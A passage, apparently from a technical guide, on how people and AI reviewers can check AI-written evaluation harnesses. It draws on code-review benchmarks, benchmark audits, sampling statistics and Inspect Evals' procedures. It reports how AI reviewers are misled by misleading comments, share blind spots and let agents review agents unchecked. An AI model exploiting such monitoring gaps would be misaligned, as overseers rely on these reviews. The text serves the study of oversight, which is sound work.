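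Performance fell by up to 25.5% on the private repositories. In the public tasks, 46% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 23% in the private ones, and this difference explained about a fifth of the gap. The private code also required more specialist knowledge, and the models could not have seen it in training. An internal harness is much smaller than these repositories but just as unfamiliar to the model, so the private results are probably the better guide to how well a model would review one.

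Across six leading models, the reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs, but they reported something about it in 80.2% and identified the bug in 56.2%. They mostly read and searched, and only 8% of their steps ran code.

Some reviewers also believed the author's description of the code. In one task from Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code was supposed to do. A comment such as "skip broken machines" above the sales harness's "on error" branch could mislead an AI reviewer in the same way.

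### Why CRBugBench does not compare AI with people

Yang and colleagues report that people alone caught 50% of the bugs, but this is because they chose 500 bugs that people had caught in review and 500 that people had missed. Opus 5's apparent large lead over people depends on that mix. With 800 caught bugs and 200 missed ones, people would have scored 80% and Opus 5 about 77%.

The benchmark, like Fagan's formula, counts only bugs that somebody eventually found, so neither figure is a true detection rate. The benchmark also doesn't count false alarms. Each task has one known bug, so when Opus 5 wrote six findings, the other five could have been unrecorded bugs or false alarms.

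The paper's comparison of bug types has a similar weakness. In it, people were relatively better at catching maintainability problems and AI was relatively better at catching severe bugs. But users rarely report that code is hard to maintain, so these problems enter the benchmark mainly when a human reviewer has already caught them.

### More effort or a different model

A team can try to improve its AI reviewer by having it think more or by using a stronger model. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested both on 90 patches that AI agents had written for the web framework Django. Every patch had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, but 55 were wrong according to the study's labels, which were based mostly on the stronger SWE-ABS tests. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each patch at three levels of effort. They could read the bug report and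 the code and run their own tests, but could not see the official fix or the tests behind the labels.

| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 | 2 | $0.002 |
| | Medium | 35 | 7 | $0.004 |
| | High | 28 | 4 | $0.008 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 | 2 | $0.023 |
| | Medium | 33 | 3 | $0.027 |
| | High | 27 | 3 | $0.047 |
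| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 | 2 | $0.044 |
| | Medium | 26 | 2 | $0.095 |
| | High | 25 | 2 | $0.120 |

Raising the effort setting was better value here than switching to a larger model. Raising Haiku, the smallest model, from low to high effort caught 15 more wrong patches for about half a cent per review. Replacing it with Opus at low effort caught only 6 more and cost 19 times as much. Opus at medium or high effort had the best results, but the sample is too small to show that it is better than Haiku at high effort.

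Every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches, so none was reliable enough to screen them out. But some of those acceptances may have been right. A language model compared the failing tests with the bug reports and judged that for 32 of the 55 patches, the report did not require what the test checked. When Shen and colleagues left those patches out, high effort no longer had a statistically clear advantage over low effort for any model. For six patches, the report plainly required the tested behaviour, and Opus at medium effort accepted only one of them.

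Of the 290 AI reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect that made it wrong but dismissed it as unimportant. A team that records only "pass" or "fail" would lose these descriptions, so it should keep the findings from approved changes too.

The lead author's company, Trust My Bot, makes software that runs an AI review on every code change. This is a reason for some caution, although the finding that no setting makes AI review a strong gate is unlikely to help the company sell its product.

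### A million pull requests

Experiments on single patches don't show what happens when people and AI reviewers work on the same project. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects, covering May 2022 to February 2026. They divided the projects by how they had adopted AI reviewers and measured the days from submission to decision per thousand lines changed:

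| How the project adopted AI review | Before AI reviewers | After AI agents joined |
|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 8.5 days | 6.0 days |
| Little use of early AI reviewers, then rapid use of agents | 10.4 days | 5.9 days |
| Heavy use of early AI reviewers, then agents | 5.4 days | 5.3 days |

The first two groups became significantly faster. Part of the gain may come from the measure itself, which falls whenever changes get longer and the time to a decision stays the same, because agents in those groups tended to take part in reviews of larger changes. But agent-led reviews were also less likely to last more than two days, which does not depend on a change's length, so some of the gain is probably real.

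Quality did not improve, but Zhong and colleagues measured it by counting warning signs in the review process, such as an empty description or a change of more than 500 lines, not by counting the bugs that escaped. AI-assisted reviews had more of these signs, mainly because the same reviewer more often handled at least half of an author's pull requests. That sign appeared in 16% of reviews by people alone and in 53% of those involving agents. An AI that automatically reviews every pull request will trigger it however good its reviews are.

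According to the records of who commented, when an agent started the review or several agents took part, agents did the inspection in 75% to 95% of cases. A person then typically added one short comment. On a bug fix that was then merged, one person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." This person had tried to reproduce the bug, but approved the change based largely on the agent's summary.

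*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined agent-written pull requests in popular repositories and found that 59% of those with a recorded review had reviews only from other agents. Maintainers may have read some of these changes without recording a review.

### Audits of whole benchmarks

The studies so far concern ordinary software, but two projects have used AI reviewers to check the evaluation code in published benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* describes an agent, built on Claude Opus 4.7, that reads a task's instruction, tests, answer and environment. For each suspected fault, the agent reports the severity, the files that contain the evidence, the likely effect on the results and a suggested fix.

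The agent audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a major fault, one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of them. The rate ranged from 13% in mathematics, where most answers are single numbers, to 42% in safety and alignment, where grading is more complicated.

The researchers had people check 56 of the reported major faults, drawn from 12 well-known benchmarks. The checkers fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%, so 9% to 27% were false alarms, depending on how partial confirmations are counted. If the 73% rate held across all the benchmarks, about 19% of all tasks would have a major fault, but the 12 well-known benchmarks may not represent the other 156. Checking all 14,024 reported major faults at five minutes each would take about 1,170 hours.

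To measure what the agent misses, the researchers used 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed independently. An audit with Opus 4.6 fully identified 14 of them and partly identified 3 more. On the BIXBench questions used to test BenchGuard, the agent found 15 of the 24 known issues, while BenchGuard found 13 with the same model.

That Terminal-Bench audit could also read the logs of earlier runs, which seem to help considerably. On average, an audit without logs flagged only 53% of the major faults that an audit with logs reported. Precision was also higher with logs. On SWE-bench Verified, people fully confirmed 23 of 25 faults found this way. A harness team should therefore give its AI reviewer logs from some trial runs along with the code.

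*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited individual attempts instead of tasks. Its agent, built on GPT-5.5, starts with an attempt that a benchmark's grader has accepted. The agent lists the instruction's requirements and writes a test for any that the attempt seems to break. A test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the attempt fails it. A second agent then discards tests of behaviour that the instruction doesn't ask for.

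The audit rejected 1,545 (34.4%) of the 4,487 accepted attempts on five coding benchmarks, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. One rejected attempt was for Navidrome, a music server, where the task included storing album cover locations in a new database column. The attempt never created the column, but the benchmark accepted it because the only test it ran checked that the program had collected the name of an image file.

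On SWE-bench Verified, the audit rejected 7.6% of the accepted attempts, while SWE-ABS rejected one in five. The attempts came from different models, but the difference is probably partly because TestJack discards tests that require more than the instruction asks. That explanation would fit the doubts about the SWE-ABS labels in the Django experiment.

TestJack relies on the reference solution and a second agent for confirmation, not on a person, so its rate of false alarms is unknown. It also inherits any misunderstanding in the reference solution. For example, if the reference averages items instead of orders, a correct test fails on it, and TestJack discards the test.

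A cheaper version of the audit shows why a person should check the results before anyone corrects a score. It examines up to three attempts per task and reruns the resulting tests on the other attempts. It recovered 72.4% of the full audit's rejections at 15.4% of the cost, but the full audit agreed with only 49.2% of its rejections. On the DeepSWE benchmark, the full audit lowers the success rate from 45.7% to 25.8%, while the cheaper version would lower it to 16.5%. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to ambiguous instructions, which a person would have to resolve.

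### When a person and an AI miss the same defect

Suppose a harness contains 100 defects. A person reading alone misses 40 of them, and an AI misses 28. If the two sets of misses are independent, the AI also misses 28% of the person's 40, so 11.2 defects escape both on average. If all 28 of the AI's misses are among the person's 40, then 28 escape both, and the person has added nothing to the AI's review. The general formula is:

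share missed by both = share the person misses × share of those that the AI also misses

CRBugBench gives a rough estimate of the last term. Counting only its top five findings, Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that people had caught and 35.8% of those that people had missed, so bugs that are hard for people seem to be harder for the AI too. If a person misses 40% of bugs, the person and the AI would both miss 0.40 × 0.358, or 14.3%. That is more than if their misses were independent, but much less than if they overlapped completely. The estimate is shaky, because tracing later bugs back to their source is error-prone and some of the tasks the AI failed may have been impossible.

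The overlap also depends on how the person and the AI work together. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from an AI's review found no more of the seeded issues than those who worked unaided. A person who only checks the AI's list will find none of the 28 defects the AI missed, even if that person could have found 16 or 17 by reading independently. The benefit of two readers therefore depends on the person reading first, as Tufano and colleagues suggest.

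Two AI reviewers can also make the same mistakes. In the Django experiment, Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have accepted about 13 of the same patches, but both accepted 21. Adding Haiku to Opus would have caught only 5 more wrong patches. Some of this overlap may come from the disputed labels, since two good reviewers should both accept a patch that is correct but labeled wrong.

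### Reviewers from the author's model family

Two sessions of one model may misread a task in the same way, and so may different models from the same family, because they share much of their training. Earlier research that Shen and colleagues cite found that language models used as judges tend to favour their own answers.

The review studies described here do not settle how much reviewers' shared mistakes depend on model family. Opus and Haiku made many of the same mistakes in the Django experiment, but it had no reviewer from another company, and such a reviewer might have made them too. In the Selenium task, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI approved the same faulty condition, so some blind spots extend beyond one family.

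Memory of the training data could be one cause. Without seeing any code, Opus 5.5 could reproduce about two thirds of the lines that were in the official Django fixes but not in the bug reports. Reviews that drew on this memory accepted 71% of the wrong patches, while other reviews accepted 46%. The model may have approved patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, though the bugs whose fixes it remembered may also have been harder to judge. Models from different companies train on much of the same public code, so using another company's model would not necessarily remove this problem.

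Yang and colleagues compared combining three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol with combining one review each by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The three GPT-5.6 Sol reviews together found 60.8% of the public bugs in their top five findings, the mixed reviews found 59.8%, and a single GPT-5.6 Sol review found 57.3%. The extra reviews helped a little, but mixing models did not improve on repeating one, perhaps because the agent that merged the three lists dropped findings that only one model had made. BenchGuard's results look more favourable to mixing models, since its five models together found many more issues than the best one alone, but five runs of a single model might also have found more than one run.

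One of TestJack's rules could hide a mistake that the models share. When most models ignore a requirement that the instruction only implies, TestJack treats the instruction as faulty and leaves the attempts' scores unchanged. This is fair if the instruction is ambiguous, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the models may all have misread a clear instruction.

A direct test of whether models are worse at reviewing their own family's code would need authors and reviewers from at least two families. Suppose Claude misses 40% of the faults in Claude-written harnesses and GPT misses 30% of them. GPT may just be the better reviewer. But if GPT also misses 40% of the faults in GPT-written harnesses and Claude misses 30% of those, then each family is worse at reviewing its own code. Until a team has such figures for its own harnesses, using a reviewer from another family is an easy precaution,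 but the team should not multiply the two miss rates as if the misses were independent.

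## Deciding what a person reads and what a sample can show

Tests and AI reviewers reduce the amount a person has to read, but someone still has to choose which files to open. Thelin, Runeson and Wohlin note in *An Experimental Comparison of Usage-Based and Checklist-Based Reading* that many reading techniques are designed to find as many faults as possible, regardless of their importance. This approach is poorly suited to a harness, because one wrong line of aggregation code can do more damage than a dozen faulty tasks.

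### A rule for spending reading time

A team can rank the parts of a harness by how many scores a fault there would change and how likely a test is to expose the fault. Parts that affect many scores and are hard to test deserve the most review time. The team can also identify the parts that can't be judged without knowing the evaluation's purpose, which need a human reader who knows it.

Suppose the sales harness has grown to 300 tasks and 20,000 lines. The shared code takes up 800 lines, including a common function that compares outputs, and each task has 64 lines of its own. The rule then gives roughly this plan:

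| Part | Tasks a fault affects | Would a test expose it? | Needs knowledge of the purpose? | What a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | All | Yes, if someone has worked out the right totals | Yes | Everything |
| Shared comparison function | All | Usually, with known answers | Sometimes | Everything |
| Environment and trial code | All | Partly | Rarely | Everything |
| Instructions and hidden tables | One | Seldom, if the tests share a misreading | Yes | A random sample |
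| Task graders and reference solutions | One | Often | Sometimes | The same sample |
| Progress display | None | Irrelevant | No | Nothing |

Reading the whole harness at 300 lines an hour would take 67 hours. Reading only the shared code at 125 lines an hour, the pace of IBM's systems programmers, takes 6.4 hours, and reading 60 of the tasks at 300 lines an hour takes another 12.8. Those 19 hours are about a week's work for one person under Fagan's daily limit. The other 240 tasks get only tests and AI review.

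It can be hard to tell how many tasks use a piece of code. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, studied volunteers who were pruning a largely AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis of about 175,000 files. The volunteers' rule was to delete any definition or lemma that no other file used, but 96.5% of the 454,574 that fit this rule were in use inside their own file. In one case a text search missed a name because it came after a dot, and the deletion broke the build. A harness team that searches for a function's name could likewise mistake shared code for code that only one task needs. It is safer to run every task and record which functions it calls.

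### What a clean sample shows

Let f be the share of tasks that are faulty. If a reader picks n tasks at random and never misses a fault, the chance of finding none is (1 − f)ⁿ. To see which values of f a clean sample of 60 makes implausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − f)⁶⁰ = 0.05

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

If more than about 5% of the tasks were faulty, a sample of 60 would contain no faulty tasks less than one time in twenty. Finding none therefore gives 95% confidence that the faulty share is below 5%. For samples of more than 30 with no faults, a common shortcut estimates this limit as 3/n, where n is the sample size. Here that is 3/60, or 5%. In a harness of 300 tasks, 5% is 15 tasks. The exact limit is slightly lower, at 13, because the reader has already cleared a fifth of the harness.

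Readers miss some faults. If a share f of the tasks is faulty and the reader catches a share d of those, the chance of finding a fault in a randomly chosen task is f × d, so the limit rises to about 3/(n × d). For a reader who catches half, a clean sample of 60 shows only that fewer than about 10% of the tasks are faulty, which could be nearly 30 of the 300. Even if that reader checked all 300 and found nothing, four could be faulty, because the chance of missing all four is 0.5⁴, or 6%. Medical researchers face the same problem with side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone interpreting a count of zero to ask how thorough the search was.

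A sample with a few faults also leaves a wide range of possible fault rates. Three faulty tasks in 60 suggest a rate of 5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 14%. Yang and colleagues checked 40 bugs in CRBugBench and give a 95% interval of 80.1% to 97.4% for the share that are valid. At those rates, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks could contain between 26 and 199 invalid ones.

All of these figures require a random choice. A reader who opens the first 60 files or the 60 shortest gets no such limit.

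The calculation for an imperfect reader also assumes an independent chance of noticing the fault in each faulty task. That assumption fails when an agent writes many tasks from one template. Suppose 30 of the 300 tasks came from one template, and all 30 hidden tables lack the row with a blank amount. A sample of 60 would include about six of these tasks. If the reader had an independent 50% chance of noticing the missing row each time, the chance of overlooking it all six times would be under 2%. But someone who doesn't think of blank amounts in the first task will probably not think of them in the sixth, so the chance of overlooking all six stays close to 50%, and the 10% limit no longer holds.

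Templates also matter when the team is deciding how far to trust the next harness from the same agent. If ten templates produced all the tasks, the team has seen ten independent pieces of work, however many tasks it read. Finding all ten clean shows only that fewer than about 26% of the agent's templates are faulty. It is better to read each template in full, as shared code, and then sample the tasks to check whatever varies between them.

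### Decisions that depend on a few tasks

A limit of 5% is little help when a few tasks can change a decision. Suppose one model passes 186 of the 300 tasks and another passes 180. Even if the reader makes no mistakes, a clean sample is consistent with up to 13 faulty tasks, and seven false passes for the first model would be enough to put it behind the second. Safety thresholds can be even more sensitive. If a company adds safeguards once a model solves any of 20 dangerous tasks, it can miss the capability because of a single false fail.

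Sampling can't settle such cases, so the team should read every task that might decide them. Reading the 20 dangerous tasks would take about four hours. For the close comparison, the team should start with the tasks on which the two models got different verdicts. If the first model alone passed 28 tasks and the second alone passed 22, reading those 50 would take about 11 hours. The reader should examine both groups equally closely, because a team that checked only its favourite model's failures would correct errors only in that model's favour. Some errors would remain, because both models can pass a task that only one of them deserved to pass.

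A sample can also show where to read next. Runeson (2008), in *Sampling in software development*, describes using samples both to estimate the remaining faults and to choose which parts to inspect. In *A case study using sampling to improve software inspection effectiveness*, Runeson and Thelin (2003) tried the second use on requirements documents. Using a first sample to choose what to inspect was usually more effective than choosing at random, even though the faults were spread rather evenly. Faults in an AI-written harness may well be more clustered, which should increase the advantage. However, the team has to leave the extra readings out of its estimate of the faulty share, because it chose those tasks for being suspicious.

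### Estimating what the readers missed

The sampling limit depends on the reader's detection rate, which a team can measure with seeded defects. Suppose it plants 20 defects in a copy of the harness, and the reader finds 12 of them along with 6 real ones. The detection rate for planted defects is 12/20, or 60%. If the reader is equally good at finding real defects, those 6 are 60% of the total:

real defects = 6 × 20 / 12 = 10

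Four real defects therefore remain. Replacing the guess of one half in the sampling formula with the measured rate also lowers the limit for a clean sample of 60 tasks from 10% to 8%.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. A reader with a true detection rate anywhere from 36% to 81% could plausibly find 12 of 20, so the total could be between 7 and 17. Allowing for luck in finding the 6 real ones would widen that range.

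The planted defects must also be about as hard to find as the real ones. Takamatsu and colleagues describe experiments in which Briand and others put back 15 to 29 defects per document that people had made when writing it or discovered later in development. A harness team could do the same with its own past faults. An AI could invent defects faster, but only the kinds it can come up with, which may be the kinds it already avoids.

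With two readers, the team can use capture–recapture, which the Lucent researchers had to give up, and doesn't need to plant any defects. Suppose one reader finds 12 defects and the other finds 10, with 6 in common.

Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, derive the formula as follows. If there are N defects and the readers have independent detection rates p₁ and p₂, they can expect to find n₁ = N × p₁ and n₂ = N × p₂, with m = N × p₁ × p₂ in common. Multiplying the first two quantities and dividing by m leaves N:

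N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the two readers have found 16 different defects, so an estimated 4 remain.

Briand and his co-authors tested this and other estimators on NASA requirements documents whose defects were already known. For 29% of the 66 pairs of inspectors, the formula gave no estimate because the two inspectors had no findings in common. Few harness teams can spare four independent inspectors, and *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that with fewer than four, no model was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial.

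The estimates are too low partly because some defects are hard for everyone to find. Suppose the harness has 20 more defects that neither reader can recognise because neither knows what the evaluation is for. The true total is now 40, but the readers still find 12 and 10 defects, with 6 in common, so the formula still gives 20. Seeding fails in the same way. If the reader can recognise every kind of defect that was planted, the estimate stays at 10 no matter how many unrecognisable defects the code contains.

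The Django experiment by Shen and colleagues shows how large this error can be when the readers are AI models. Of the 55 patches labelled wrong, Opus at medium effort rejected 29, Haiku at high effort rejected 27, and both rejected 22. Capture–recapture would estimate the total at 29 × 27 / 22, or about 36, which is 19 too few. The two reviews together caught 34, so a team that relied on this estimate would think only two wrong patches remained, while 21 remained according to the study's disputed labels.

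False alarms raise the estimate instead. If the second reader in the earlier example is an AI that reports 10 false alarms along with its 10 real defects, and nobody removes them, the formula gives 12 × 20 / 6 = 40. Takamatsu's team compares this to an error in ecology, where a misread genetic sample adds a nonexistent animal that nobody can ever catch again. A person should therefore confirm each finding before counting it and record which reader made it.

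### How Inspect Evals divides the work

The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect Evals project has tried to divide this reading between people and AI agents. The project is a public repository of evaluations that began in May 2024 and, according to its *About the Register*, grew to more than 120. The charity Arcadia Impact maintained it under contract to the institute, and the nonprofit Generality Labs maintains it now. The project accepts AI-written code, so its rules apply directly to AI-written harnesses. The rules describe a procedure but don't show how many faults it catches.

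Until May 2026, anyone submitting a new evaluation to Inspect Evals had to follow its *Evaluation Checklist*. Some items required a person, while an agent could check others by reading the code. The contributor also had to supply a summary of the review, an analysis of the models' attempts, and a report on whether the evaluation's name, data and scoring fit what it claimed to measure. A human maintainer then read the code and decided whether to merge it.

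Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, the instructions for coding agents, tells an agent that is repairing an evaluation to rate its confidence that it understands each item on the checklist. If its confidence is high, the agent makes the fix; if medium, it attempts a fix and writes its questions in `UNCERTAINTIES.md`; if low, it leaves the item for a person. The file is a quick guide to where a person should look, but an agent that confidently misunderstands a requirement won't record a question about it.

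A separate automatic review comments on each pull request and ends with a note that a human must still review the change. It checks the code without running the evaluation and skips existing faults in code that the change didn't touch or make worse. That keeps the comments short, but it could let through new code that conflicts with an old default elsewhere.

The project's written standards would help with two of the three faults in the original sales harness. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* advises authors to normalise outputs before comparing them, which should prompt a reviewer to question the rejection of 48.1. It also discourages code that catches errors without a clear reason, because "failing fast is better than silently running broken code". That applies to the "on error" branch. Neither standard would reveal the missing row in the hidden table.

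For evaluations with more than 100 attempts, the contributor could limit the analysis to a random sample of 100. Under the agents' instructions, an error rate of 10% or less is good and 5% or less is ideal. By the same calculation as before, five errors in 100 attempts are consistent with a true rate of 2% to 11%, so an evaluation with an "ideal" result may have a true error rate above 10%. According to the instructions, the agents that scan the attempts may also miss subtle problems.

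Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* requires a human to review and test all AI-written production code before submitting it. A pull request opened by an agent stays a draft until its human owner has reviewed it. Contributors must also write their own replies to human reviewers, so if a maintainer asks why a line is there, the contributor at least has to find out. Requirements like these are common among projects that have a policy on AI contributions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a survey of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories in which 118 had such a policy, and 74% of those policies required human involvement.

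In 2025, users said they did not trust the project's implementations and repeated the quality checks themselves, according to a funding proposal, Manifund's *inspect evals*. They reported silent failures such as badly configured tools. On May 8, 2026, the project stopped accepting code for new evaluations because thorough checks on every submission caused too much friction and did not scale. Contributors now host the code themselves and submit a short file that points to a fixed version of it.

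Inspect Evals runs simple automatic checks on every new entry in this register. Claude also reviews each new entry, and reviews it again if its code location, task list or description changes. It confirms that the tasks exist and have data and a scorer, that the description matches the code, and that the code is not malicious. None of these checks establishes that the scorer grades correctly. Most quality checks now inform users instead of blocking a submission, so careful reading is left to whoever relies on the score. By November 2026, the project accepted pull requests only from contributors it had approved in advance, according to the notes for *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Others can report a fault with logs that demonstrate it.

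### Sending changes to different reviewers

The register reserves heavier review for changes that matter more, and developers of ordinary software are trying similar schemes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, which uses a language model to check changes for signs of safety and risk. A change can skip human review only if the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a fast lane for changes such as documentation updates and a stricter lane for core components such as an authentication database. It warns that a risky change could enter the fast lane by mistake. Yang and colleagues recommend more review effort for more complex changes. The practitioners in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also wanted evidence that the change works and a named person who would maintain it.

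When deciding which harness changes a person should read, it is better to ask whether a change can alter a verdict or a total than how complex it is. The error in METR's time horizons came down to one constant, and a reviewer who judged the fix by its length would have fast-tracked it. The team can partly automate this check by rescoring saved attempts with the new code and sending the change to a person if any score changes. The saved attempts may not run the changed line, so a change to shared grading or aggregation code should go to a person even if no score changes.

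Changes that skip human review need their own random checks. Suppose a harness team lets 1,000 changes a month through without review, and a person reads a random 60 of them and finds none that needed it. Up to 50 of the 1,000 could still have needed review, or up to 100 if the reader recognises only half of such changes.
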